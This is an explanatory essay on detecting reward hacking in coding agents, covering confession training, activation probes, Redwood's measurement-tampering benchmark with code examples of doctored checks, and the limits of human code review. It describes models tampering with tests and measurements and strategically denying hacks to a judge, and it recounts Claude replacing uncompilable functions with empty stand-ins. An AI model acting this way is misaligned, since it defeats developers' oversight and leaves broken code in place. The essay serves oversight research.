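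The condition *h* > *d*, meaning that the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials, helps show where the two sides disagree. If the judge would catch a false denial half the time, *d* is 0.5 and the model should do better by confessing. If the judge would almost never catch one, *d* might be 0.99, and the model would do worse by confessing unless the judge accepted honest confessions more than 99% of the time. Complicated hacks are also harder to explain, which lowers *h*.

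A model has more reason to confess when it can't predict which of its hacks the judge would miss. Suppose the judge would miss six of its 20 hacks. If the model can't predict which six, a denial has only a 30% chance of succeeding, so confessing is the better policy. If it can, it gets the most reward by confessing to the 14 that the judge would catch and denying the other six. So Barak and colleagues have a good argument for models that can't predict their judge well, but it weakens as models' predictions improve.

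Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer honestly about what people ask and leave out things they didn't think to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal those things because it doesn't follow a fixed form. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the written reasoning, although some of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether it had misbehaved. But confessions work even when the model produces no written reasoning. This advantage may become more important, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than before.

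A model that confesses can also draw on the internal calculations it made while producing its answer, which an outside monitor can't do. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own work with those about another model's. If the model were equally accurate about both, it might just be reviewing the code competently, without drawing on what it knew when it wrote it.

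### Looking for the hack inside the model

Researchers can also try to detect a hack without relying on what the model says. As a model reads and writes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is hacking its tests.

*hacktrace* trained probes on about 133,000 runs of a small coding model, Qwen3-8B. The best detector combined several probes with features of the finished files. Given a hack and an honest run on the same unfamiliar problem, it scored the hack higher 99.7% of the time on average. *hacktrace* also used the activations to penalise hacking during training, which cut the share of passing solutions that were hacks from 82–91% to 1–5%. The detector stayed accurate as the model changed.

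These results don't show that the detector can find hacks that a reader would miss. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels after reading the original and final files and the test results. In the test data for problems where agents could edit the tests, 98.2% of the hacks involved test edits, which are visible in a diff. If GPT-5.4 missed a hack, it labelled the run honest, so a detector that flagged the run would score worse.

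*hacktrace* also shows how much a probe depends on its labels. The researchers trained some probes to recognise any attempted shortcut and others to recognise only successful ones. On problems with editable tests, the probes trained on successful shortcuts detected successful hacks well, but ranked an attempted shortcut above an honest run only 13% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of probe used the same activations and differed only in their labels. A probe therefore learns a pattern that predicts its labels, which is not necessarily whether the model considers its work a hack. If a reviewer's blind spots shaped those labels, the probe may learn them too.

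Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, avoided such labels during training. They trained two versions of each of three small models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. A classifier then learned to tell the versions apart by their activations. On models trained with a mixture of both kinds of example, it achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95, and signs of hacking often appeared early in the response. But Wilhelm and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the truth, so if the classifier correctly flagged a hack that GPT-4o had missed, it counted as a false alarm. They also tested the classifier on individual answers, not the work of coding agents.

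*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) fits the question better because it looks for separate signs in a model's activations of whether a program is correct, whether it will pass a flawed check, and how someone could exploit the check. The researchers sorted a fixed set of programs by their scores on the flawed check and on a more reliable one. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a hack by reading it, so the set could include hacks that a text monitor would miss. However, the probes measure how the model assesses programs it is given, which may differ from what it knows about a program it has just written.

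In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a range of models that lie. The best methods used prompts that encouraged honesty and further training on general examples that discouraged deception. Examining activations therefore isn't necessarily the best approach when a model says something it believes to be false.

None of these studies measures how many of the coding hacks missed by a text monitor the agent admits to, or how many could be detected from its activations. Researchers could test this with *ImpossibleBench*, where Opus 4 missed more than a third of the known cheating on whole projects, by questioning the agent about the runs it missed. If the agent admitted to cheating in most of them, developers would have good evidence that it can tell them more than a monitor can. Denials would be harder to interpret, because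 an agent such as the one that reversed the order of the Django settings may honestly have misunderstood the task.

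## What happened when researchers rebuilt the vault in code?

When a coding agent denies a hack, it is often unclear what it knew. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a small vault in code, where they know whether the diamond is there, and training a model to predict what the cameras will show. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023).

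The researchers study what happens when an AI manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. One of their examples is a coding model that forces its tests to pass instead of doing the task. The models in their experiments had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

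### A vault made of a list

In the dataset based on the thought experiment, the vault is a Python list that starts with one item, a diamond. A "protector" runs a few lines of code that may change the list, and then a "robber" does the same. Three print statements replace the cameras. They show whether the shiniest thing in the vault has a shine of 5, whether the hardest thing has a hardness of 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. A diamond passes all three checks.

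Here is one example in simplified form:

```
protector: add a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list
robber:    take the last item
```

The robber gets the glass, the diamond stays, and all three checks are positive. Roger and colleagues call this a real positive. In the next example the checks are also positive, but the diamond is gone:

```
protector: make the shine check always answer 5
protector: put a hard rock at the front of the list
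protector: make the vault always print as if it held a diamond
robber:    take the last item
```

This example is a fake positive. The robber takes the diamond and leaves the rock, which is hard enough to pass the hardness check. The other two checks no longer depend on what is in the vault. It combines a counterfeit diamond with a doctored camera.

### What the detector learns from

The researchers wrote 105 templates for such actions by hand and filled them in automatically to produce thousands of variations. With the 29 easy templates, the checks are never positive when the diamond is gone. The other 76 can make some or all of the checks positive even when it is gone.

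The 5,000 "trusted" snippets use only easy templates, so the checks always give the right answer. The 20,000 "untrusted" snippets use both kinds of template:

| Result of the three checks | Is the diamond there? | Share of untrusted snippets |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Yes | 40% |
| All positive | No | 10% |
| All negative | No | 35% |
| Some positive, some negative | Almost always no | 15% |

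A developer who relied on the checks would therefore be wrong about one in five of the untrusted snippets that passed all three.

The researchers first trained a small language model to read a snippet and predict the three results. This model corresponds to the predictor in the thought experiment. They then tried to turn it into a detector that could distinguish real positives from fake ones. Its training could use the code, the results of the checks and which snippets were trusted, but not whether the diamond was really there in an untrusted snippet. The vault's owner similarly has reliable labels for easy cases and only the camera for the rest.

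The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers reserved the true answers for this scoring and for training a comparison detector that showed what was achievable.

A capable chatbot could probably have solved some of these datasets if simply asked. Roger and colleagues avoided this approach because they expect it to fail in the cases that matter most, where the model understands more than people do. A chatbot's training text contains many examples of what people would believe about a diamond, but none where the right answer required superhuman understanding, so it might answer as a human simulator would.

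### Stories, altered texts and functions

The other three datasets have the same structure. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the website and the transaction records. In another dataset, the task is to determine whether a text meets a certain condition, and the measurements are three features that a model should add to the text if it does. Other instructions can call for similar features when the condition isn't met. The researchers call this dataset very artificial and convoluted.

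The last dataset, about whether functions are correct, is the closest to coding agents. A function is a small program that takes inputs and returns a result. The model receives a description of the task, five to ten tests and a function, and the measurements are the test results. In a shortened example, the function should add two numbers, but it doubles the first and ignores the second. It passes both tests, which check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, but would fail on 1 + 2.

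The function in this example is wrong in a way that the tests don't reveal, but nobody tampers with anything. It resembles special-casing more than test tampering, though only loosely, because the function doesn't recognise the test inputs. The researchers had an AI write wrong functions that would fail some tests but not all of them, for instance by mishandling an unusual input. They limited the trusted set to functions of four lines or fewer and removed any that were wrong but passed at least one test.

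### Two ways to find the fakes

One simple baseline trains a model only on the trusted examples and relies on what it learns carrying over to the rest. This is also the natural plan for training the vault's reporter. Another baseline uses the predictor unchanged, on the assumption that it will assign a higher probability to a positive result when the diamond is really there.

The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses the snippets whose checks disagree. If the robber takes the diamond after the protector has doctored only the shine check, that check is positive and the other two are negative. All three would agree without tampering, so the disagreement shows that tampering occurred. The researchers trained a probe on the predictor's activations to tell these snippets from the trusted ones. They hoped the probe would learn how the predictor represents tampering,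 and so recognise cases where tampering fooled all three checks.

Exclusion fine-tuning relies on a guess that the predictor computes whether the diamond is there, separately detects signs that someone has doctored each check, and combines these to predict the results. The researchers continued to train it to predict each check on all the data. They also trained it to predict whether all three checks would be positive, but left out the untrusted snippets where all three were positive. This second prediction should come to depend on the diamond alone, because it is never trained on examples where doctoring made all three checks positive.

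| Dataset | Probing for evidence of tampering | Exclusion fine-tuning | Detector trained on the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 0.93, better than the simple baselines | 0.89, better than the simple baselines | Better than both |
| Stories | Best of the techniques, but far from perfect | Poor | Almost perfect |
| Altered texts | Clearly better than the simple baselines | Did not work | Clearly better |
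| Functions | Worse than the simple baselines | Worse than the simple baselines | Much better, but still weak |

The paper's results section says that no technique came close to the detector trained on the true answers in the vault experiment, but its summary says that four did. Either way, the probe found most of the fakes without anyone labelling one. It did about as well on snippets with tricks held out of its training. The researchers also chose a cut-off without labels, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes, and the probe let through 3.8%.

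It is less clear that the probe was reading the predictor's knowledge of a theft. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores barely changed. They took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data rather than relying on what they had learned about code. Exclusion fine-tuning also worked for a different reason from the one that inspired it. Leaving out the untrusted positives altogether scored 0.90, slightly higher than the full method, so training on individual checks wasn't responsible for the method's success.

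The results showed a risk in training a reporter on easy cases. When the researchers trained a probe only on trusted stories, it scored well below 0.5, which means it usually ranked the fake successes above the real ones. The probe had learned a pattern that held in easy stories but was misleading in hard ones.

### Failed attempts leave evidence

Roger and colleagues argue that tampering may be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general. If an AI tries to hack two cameras but succeeds with only one, their pictures disagree. If it hacks both badly, the footage looks fake. When an honest plan fails, it usually leaves the vault empty, and both cameras show that. A detector can learn from failed tampering attempts and then look for the same activity in attempts that succeeded.

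This use of several sensors only requires some attacks to fail visibly, so that the detector has examples. Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on using several sensors in a way that requires at least one to survive every attack.

The researchers also expect the three checks to agree for different reasons depending on whether the diamond is there. If it is, the diamond makes all three positive, but if it is missing, each positive result comes from a different trick, which a predictor may have to calculate separately. The Alignment Research Center made a similar point about a diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason or for another.

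Neither argument works well for the functions. A program that passes seven tests and fails three is usually faulty, so disagreement between tests isn't a sign of tampering. The predictor may also be able to predict a pass without working out whether the function is correct, by tracing only the lines that a particular test uses and checking that they give the expected answer. The researchers' model was also poor at predicting test results, scoring about 0.8. They don't know whether their techniques failed because of a real weakness or because the dataset was unrealistic.

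Coding agents can leave clearer evidence than these functions do. If a program passes the agent's copy of a test but fails the developer's original, an ordinary bug can't explain the difference. Developers could use such cases to train a probe for test tampering. But special-casing leaves no such difference, because the program passes both copies.

An agent that learns from its rewards may also stop leaving evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues point out that training favours tampering that fools every measurement, so the failed attempts that the detector relies on could become rare. They suggest having people deliberately produce partial tampering, or training a copy of the model with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements. Some tampering might leave no trace even when it fails.

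### Can developers measure enough?

All of this requires several measurements that are trustworthy unless someone tampers with them. Roger and colleagues think reliable detection of tampering would still solve ELK in nearly all ordinary cases that involve a concrete outcome people can measure. In their example, an AI runs a power plant, and the likely failures, such as hacking the electricity meters or buying power instead of generating it, have effects that people could measure within days.

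A researcher who had used the benchmark objected in a review that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The paper agrees in part, acknowledging that measurements capture only short-term effects that people understand, and that some things are too expensive to measure several times. If people could recognise the value of an AI's research only once it was finished, measurements along the way wouldn't reveal that the AI was deliberately doing poor work.

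Software falls between the power plant and the research. A developer can easily measure in several ways whether a program sorts a list. It is much harder to measure whether a large system will be secure or easy to change in two years, and adding tests of what it does today doesn't help much.

The reviewer also found the boundary between measurement tampering and other reward hacks too vague. The Redwood researchers admit a similar problem in a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. Weak-to-strong generalization means getting good results from a strong model when its supervisor understands less than it does. The researchers argue that tampering is a more promising case than the general problem because of the two features described above, but say they have no precise definition of when a dataset has them.

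In the comments, a defender of the approach hoped that an AI would represent tampering and acceptable behaviour differently, because the two get high ratings for different reasons. Another reader replied that training an AI not to tamper would discourage it from developing that distinction, but thought this was less of a problem where people can oversee the AI effectively. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers used fixed sets of examples and never trained a model to evade the detector.

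### What the coded vault keeps and leaves out

Like the thought experiment, the experiments use a model trained to predict the measurements, which a coding agent may lack. They also keep the same order of events, because the detector needs only the code, so a developer could reject a plan before running it, as the vault's owner would want to.

In these experiments, however, the researchers wrote the tampering tricks and the model only reads them, so the results don't show that it could have thought of them or would want to hide them. A person can also work out where the diamond went by reading each snippet, or by running the code and looking at the list. The researchers made these cases "hard" by withholding the answers from the detector, whereas in the original vault nobody knows the answers.

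The scoring also leaves out cases where the protector doctors a check although the diamond is safe, much as some coding models replace their tests when their program already works. Such snippets made up half of the generated data. The researchers kept them for training but removed them from the final test, because a probe that detects diamonds and one that detects tampering would both discourage an AI from tampering. We therefore can't tell from the score which of the two the probe detects. Either may be enough for rewarding an agent. But the goal in ELK is to find out whether the diamond is there, and a probe that detects tampering would give the wrong answer whenever someone doctored a camera in a vault that still held its diamond.

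### Work since then

Few researchers have used the benchmark. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report the most recent results in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They tested new methods on the vault and the stories. Probing for evidence of tampering still did best, scoring 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They give the original scores as 0.95 and 0.86, but warn against comparing the two sets directly because their predictor may have differed slightly from the original. They didn't test the functions, where the older techniques had failed.

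Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, is meant to separate the direct translator from the human simulator when both fit the trusted data equally well. It trains two classifiers to fit that data, finds the untrusted examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. One classifier should end up predicting what the measurements show, and the other whether the diamond is there. Daniels and colleagues assume that tampering occurs only when the diamond is gone, so they trust whichever classifier is trained to answer "no" when the two disagree.

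ACE came within one percentage point of the tampering probe on the vault and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. It used no measurements from the untrusted examples, so it might still work against an agent that never leaves a failed attempt behind. But someone has to specify roughly how often the two classifiers should disagree. The researchers set this to at least 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes. A developer with a real agent wouldn't know the share of fakes. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

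Researchers have also tested, without using this benchmark, whether a detector can notice that a model is working in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests detectors on models trained to behave abnormally in certain situations. The detectors were trained on easy examples with correct labels and sometimes worked very well on harder ones, but the results varied a great deal from one model to another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that measures how far trusted data can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. It scored at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), even when the backdoors were disguised in the model's activations. A planted trigger is a much more clearly defined anomaly than a program that handles most inputs correctly.

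### A monitor that predicts test results

In MacDermott's second argument, developers would train a monitor to predict whether an agent's code will pass its tests, giving the coding case a predictor like the vault's. Every test run provides a correct answer, so they would have plenty of data without anyone having to label hacks.

If the monitor became extremely good at this, it might distinguish hacks from working programs, but its training wouldn't make it report the hacks. Developers would then have to extract this information from the monitor, which is an ELK problem even if the agent that wrote the code acted from habit. MacDermott adds that the same problem would arise if developers already had such a predictor and hadn't trained one for this purpose.

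He compares the monitor to the model in the function dataset, so that dataset's poor results are relevant. They don't refute him, because that model was far from extremely good at predicting tests. But a predictor might follow only the lines of code that a test uses, which is a problem for his argument. For example, the sorting program has a separate rule for each of its three test lists. To predict that it passes the test on 2, 1, a monitor needs to find the rule for that list and see that it returns 1, 2. It doesn't need to work out what happens to 8, 5, 7. The monitor would know that the answer came from a special rule, which may be enough to expose the hack, but it might not know that the program is broken.

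Test tampering suits the argument better. If an agent replaced the script that runs the tests with one that always reports success, a monitor that ignored the replacement would predict failures for every broken program and would often be wrong. But here too, the monitor could learn to predict success from the script alone, without examining the program.

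## How much of the code that agents write can people still review?

Developers would have less need for probes and trained monitors if a person read every diff, because a reader can recognise most of the hacks that researchers have described. Programmers usually review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges them. This works best when a colleague can read a change faster than its author can write the next one.

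Agents have upset that balance. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic first released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and because people didn't type all of the remaining lines. Its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

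A company that builds a coding agent is not typical. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive put the AI-written share of its code at about 30%. It also cites a study of Python functions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which found that AI wrote about 29% of those from the United States. These figures are older, and they measure slightly different things.

### Twice the work for each reviewer

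The most detailed record of what happens to review is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI use accounts for only part of that increase, since He and colleagues estimated, by comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, that it had multiplied output by about 1.46.

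The pull requests also grew longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
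| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. They seem unlikely to have examined each one as closely, although a reviewer who approves silently may have read a few correct lines and found nothing to criticise. Nearly a third of the pull requests had no human review, so even an obvious hack in one of them could have gone unseen.

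People who did comment on changes didn't get any faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging or closing, compared with at least 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

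### What a steady revert rate can show

Despite all this, the usual measures of code problems barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were not noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

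A steady merge rate is weak evidence about review quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. Reverts are more informative, because developers would have had to undo more changes if careless review had let through many that broke the product. He et al. read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that they can't rule out defects these measures miss.

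A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and careful reviewers would catch 20 of those. If the reviewers stop reading, the company merges those 20 as well. The share of changes that developers have to revert rises by two percentage points if all 20 fail visibly, but it doesn't rise at all if they fail only on inputs that no test or customer has tried yet. Reward hacks tend to be the second kind, because the agent earned its reward by passing the checks.

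The flat rate could also mean that the old reviews never caught many faults, in which case the company lost little when people stopped writing them. The data can't distinguish this explanation from a growing number of undiscovered faults.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can also mislead, because it falls as pull requests multiply, even if the number of reverts stays the same. He and colleagues estimate that at the usage levels of April 2026, AI had raised the number of reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4 and the number of all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. By this estimate, developers were undoing more changes even though reverts made up a smaller share of their pull requests.

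### Public projects

Review is even less consistent in public software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. AI often did all the reviewing on the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests.

These projects differ in how much code they review, whoever wrote it. In those that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, which doesn't suggest that people neglect code because an agent wrote it. The objection that anyone can see a hack in the diff holds only if someone reads the diff, and many projects had no such reader even for code that people wrote.

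People's comments in those reviews did differ. On human-written changes, 94% of their comments were ordinary review remarks, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). On agent-written changes, 66% were ordinary remarks and another quarter were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. A person who gives such an instruction is supervising the work but may not have read the code.

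When people review an agent's code, they don't seem to approve it without scrutiny. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of 239 practitioners said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first, though they described much the same checks for AI-written and human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but they did find about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes and about 20% more time between the first human review and the merge. The problem is therefore more that people review too little of the code than that they trust it too readily.

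### A million lines in eleven days

Some changes are too large for a person to read in full before merging. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one that Sumner supervised alone. He created Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. It consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and he wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled the project. In May 2026 he had Claude translate it in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once at peak. The change he merged added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent.

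He relied on several things in place of reading every line:

- Bun already had a large test suite, written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. A full run made between 1.0 and 1.4 million individual checks, depending on the operating system. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that nothing was skipping them.
- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They received the diff without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
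- When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it and didn't repair the code by hand.
- He read a lot of the code himself beside the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching the differences between the two.

These precautions work well against the hacks discussed so far. Someone who counts the tests will notice if an agent has deleted or skipped any, and special-casing a million checks would take so much code that it would be easy to spot.

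Claude did something close to reward hacking when Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile. It interpreted this as allowing it to replace functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, and it began writing suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He could spot it without reading all the code because it kept recurring, but a shortcut that Claude took only once, in one of the 1,448 files, would have been much harder to find this way.

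The rewrite caused 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. In one, a line of the old program both checked a condition and updated a list. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of check from the finished product, so the update was removed too. The fault didn't appear in the version that developers use for debugging. Somebody comparing the two lines could well have approved the change, so reading all the code wouldn't have guaranteed a better result. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

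Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program is a trusted reference and its tests existed before the agent began. Still, there are other examples besides Bun. Anthropic reports that its developers, working individually, moved ten code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines within a month.

### How long the reading would take

At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 1,339 hours, or about 33 working weeks of 40 hours, to read the 535,496 lines of Zig once. At 200 lines an hour, all the reading times would double. The table also includes the change that Sumner merged and the monthly output of one developer at the company that He and colleagues studied.

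| Code to read once | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's original Zig code | 535,496 | 1,339 | 33 |
| Lines added by the Rust version | 1,009,272 | 2,523 | 63 |
| One developer's month, early 2025 | 5,246 | 13 | 0.3 |
| One developer's month, April 2026 | 12,505 | 31 | 0.8 |

At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and this reader would need more than three hours to read one minute's output. To read the whole Rust version in the 11 days it took to produce, a person would have to read more than one line per second, day and night.

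Developers at the ordinary company could still review all the code, though it would be a heavy burden. If each read as much as one colleague wrote, they would spend 31 hours a month on it, up from 13, or about a fifth of their working time. Human review declined there at least partly because people had other uses for their time. For something like the Bun rewrite, one engineer could not have made enough time for review, however they rearranged their week.

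These figures measure how much attention code gets, not how hard it is to evaluate. Someone reading 400 lines an hour spends nine seconds on each line, which is plenty of time to read the Django change but may not be enough to see what is wrong with it. A thousand lines of mechanical translation may need less thought than twenty lines that decide who can log in. Code that nobody has read isn't necessarily ELK-hard, since its owner might still be able to pay someone to read it.

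### Reading with an AI's help

Reading speed doesn't measure how many faults a reader finds. To measure that, researchers would need to plant faults in AI-written changes of various lengths and count how many faults reviewers miss as the changes get longer and the reading gets faster. An older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), instead tested whether an AI's comments help reviewers. It had 29 professional developers review code in one of three ways: unaided, starting from a review by ChatGPT, or starting from a review that the researchers wrote to cover every major issue and ChatGPT then rephrased.

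Developers who received an automated review concentrated on the places it pointed to and may have overlooked others. They spent as much time checking the comments as the comments saved them, and they were no more confident in their conclusions. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a review tool used in industry, likewise found no conclusive evidence that the tool saved time. Today's models write much better reviews than those of 2024, so the results on time may no longer hold. I expect the effect on attention to last longer, because a more reliable assistant gives people even less reason to look elsewhere.

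That effect matters when people and monitors work together. In a hypothetical case, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 40% of hacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of hacks get past both. If the person reviews only the code the monitor flags, at least 40% do, because the person never sees the hacks the monitor missed.

AI reviewers catch some bugs that people miss. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code changes before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Some of the company's engineers had missed each of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, although the AI would have missed the other two thirds as well.

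AI reviewers miss some bugs because recognizing them takes knowledge that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small set of experiments on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. AI reviewers found a bug every time, sometimes or never, depending on how much specialist knowledge it required. One function estimated a rate between two known values using a method that was wrong for its field. In all five reviews, Claude objected to an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct. The code was tidy and logically sound, and nothing in it mentioned the convention it broke.

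A person who knew the convention might have caught that bug in a minute if someone had sent them the function. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. Choosing well is hard because the company has to guess where the faults are before anyone has looked. The agent that wrote the code may be able to guess better than the company can.

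## What would make a coding case as hard as the camera case?

An agent's knowledge of its own code matters most when nobody else can find the fault. A reviewer who hasn't opened a file can still open it, but the vault's owner could study the footage and the commands indefinitely without learning that the diamond is gone. A coding case is as hard as the camera case only when reviewers couldn't find the fault however long they studied the evidence. Christiano and colleagues work out how the owner could end up unable to detect the theft by giving the owner more and more help and asking each time what it would fail to reveal.

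### How much help the owner can get

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation in which that training fails. The builder first proposes using people's labels for easy cases, then labels from a trusted operator for their own attempts at tampering. The breaker defeats both proposals, because a reporter can fit all the labels by predicting what a sufficiently diligent person would conclude.

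The builder then gives the operator AI assistants that run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain what they find. Christiano and colleagues assume the best about these assistants, including that they are honest. With their help, the operator could learn new physics, use it to attack the vault's computer in ways that no unaided person would think of, and label those attacks correctly. The operator might even find the attack that exploits an unknown fact about transistors.

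The breaker replies that two different learning processes need not yield the same knowledge for the same effort. The vault's AI learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to fit its training data, whereas the assistants improve people's understanding by making changes that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less effort than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

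*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls for a solution that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the AI. A developer could easily skip a safeguard that took several times as much computation as the system itself. This limit on computation also limits how much the owner can understand, and the AI may know things beyond that.

The same sequence works for code:

| Source of the labels | Reporter that fits them without being honest | What it would miss |
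|---|---|---|
| Reviewers label easy cases | Predicts an ordinary reviewer's verdict | A hack that an ordinary reviewer overlooks |
| A trusted programmer plants faults and labels them | Predicts a reviewer who checks for every trick a programmer could think of | A trick that no programmer would think of |
| The programmer also has AI assistants | Predicts the best-informed reviewer the budget allows | A trick that would cost too much to understand |

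In the builder's last proposal, people adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos. A search could find this picture without anyone discovering it through experiments. But the picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people wouldn't know how to label anything except the video itself. This is less of a worry for ordinary software, because people designed it around ideas such as files and lists.

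In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main kinds of proposal and a counterexample to each. One proposal imagines a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on every attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter should describe the ninth and tenth attempts similarly, while a human simulator would suddenly change its answer. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for sudden changes in its answers.

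The difficulty is deciding which situations are similar. A predictor might store what it knows as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. Small changes can have large effects in code too, as when the agent in *ImpossibleBench* removed "not" from a test.

### Four conditions

A coding case is ELK-hard if it meets four conditions:

- There is a clear fact about the program or its effects, such as whether it sends customers' data to an outside server.
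- The model's behaviour depends on that fact, so the model would have acted differently if the fact had been different.
- Reviewers can't establish the fact, even with the best help they can afford.
- Developers therefore have no labels that reward an honest answer more than a prediction of what reviewers would say.

The last condition doesn't follow from the one before it, because labels can come from events as well as from reviewers. Suppose reviewers approve a program in March and it fails in September. The developer can then label the March version faulty. That label would match an honest reporter's answer but not the answer of a reporter that predicted the reviewers' verdict.

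Such labels help, but a reporter could match the labels from September as well as those from March by learning to predict whether anyone will ever discover a fault. It would still give wrong answers about faults that nobody ever discovers, which in the vault are the thefts the owner most needs to hear about.

### Unread code and unreadable code

Suppose that *h* changes in a codebase contain hacks. Reviewers carefully read a randomly chosen share *s* of all the changes, and a careful reading reveals a hack with probability *q*. On average they will find

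*h* × *s* × *q*

hacks. If there are 20 hacks and reviewers read a tenth of the changes with a 90% chance of recognizing each hack, they find 1.8 on average. If they read everything, they find 18. A company can raise *s* by hiring more reviewers, but *q* depends on the code, the tools and what people know. Unread code has a low *s*. In unreadable code, *q* is close to zero for the fact in question at any price the company can pay, so reading all of it finds almost nothing.

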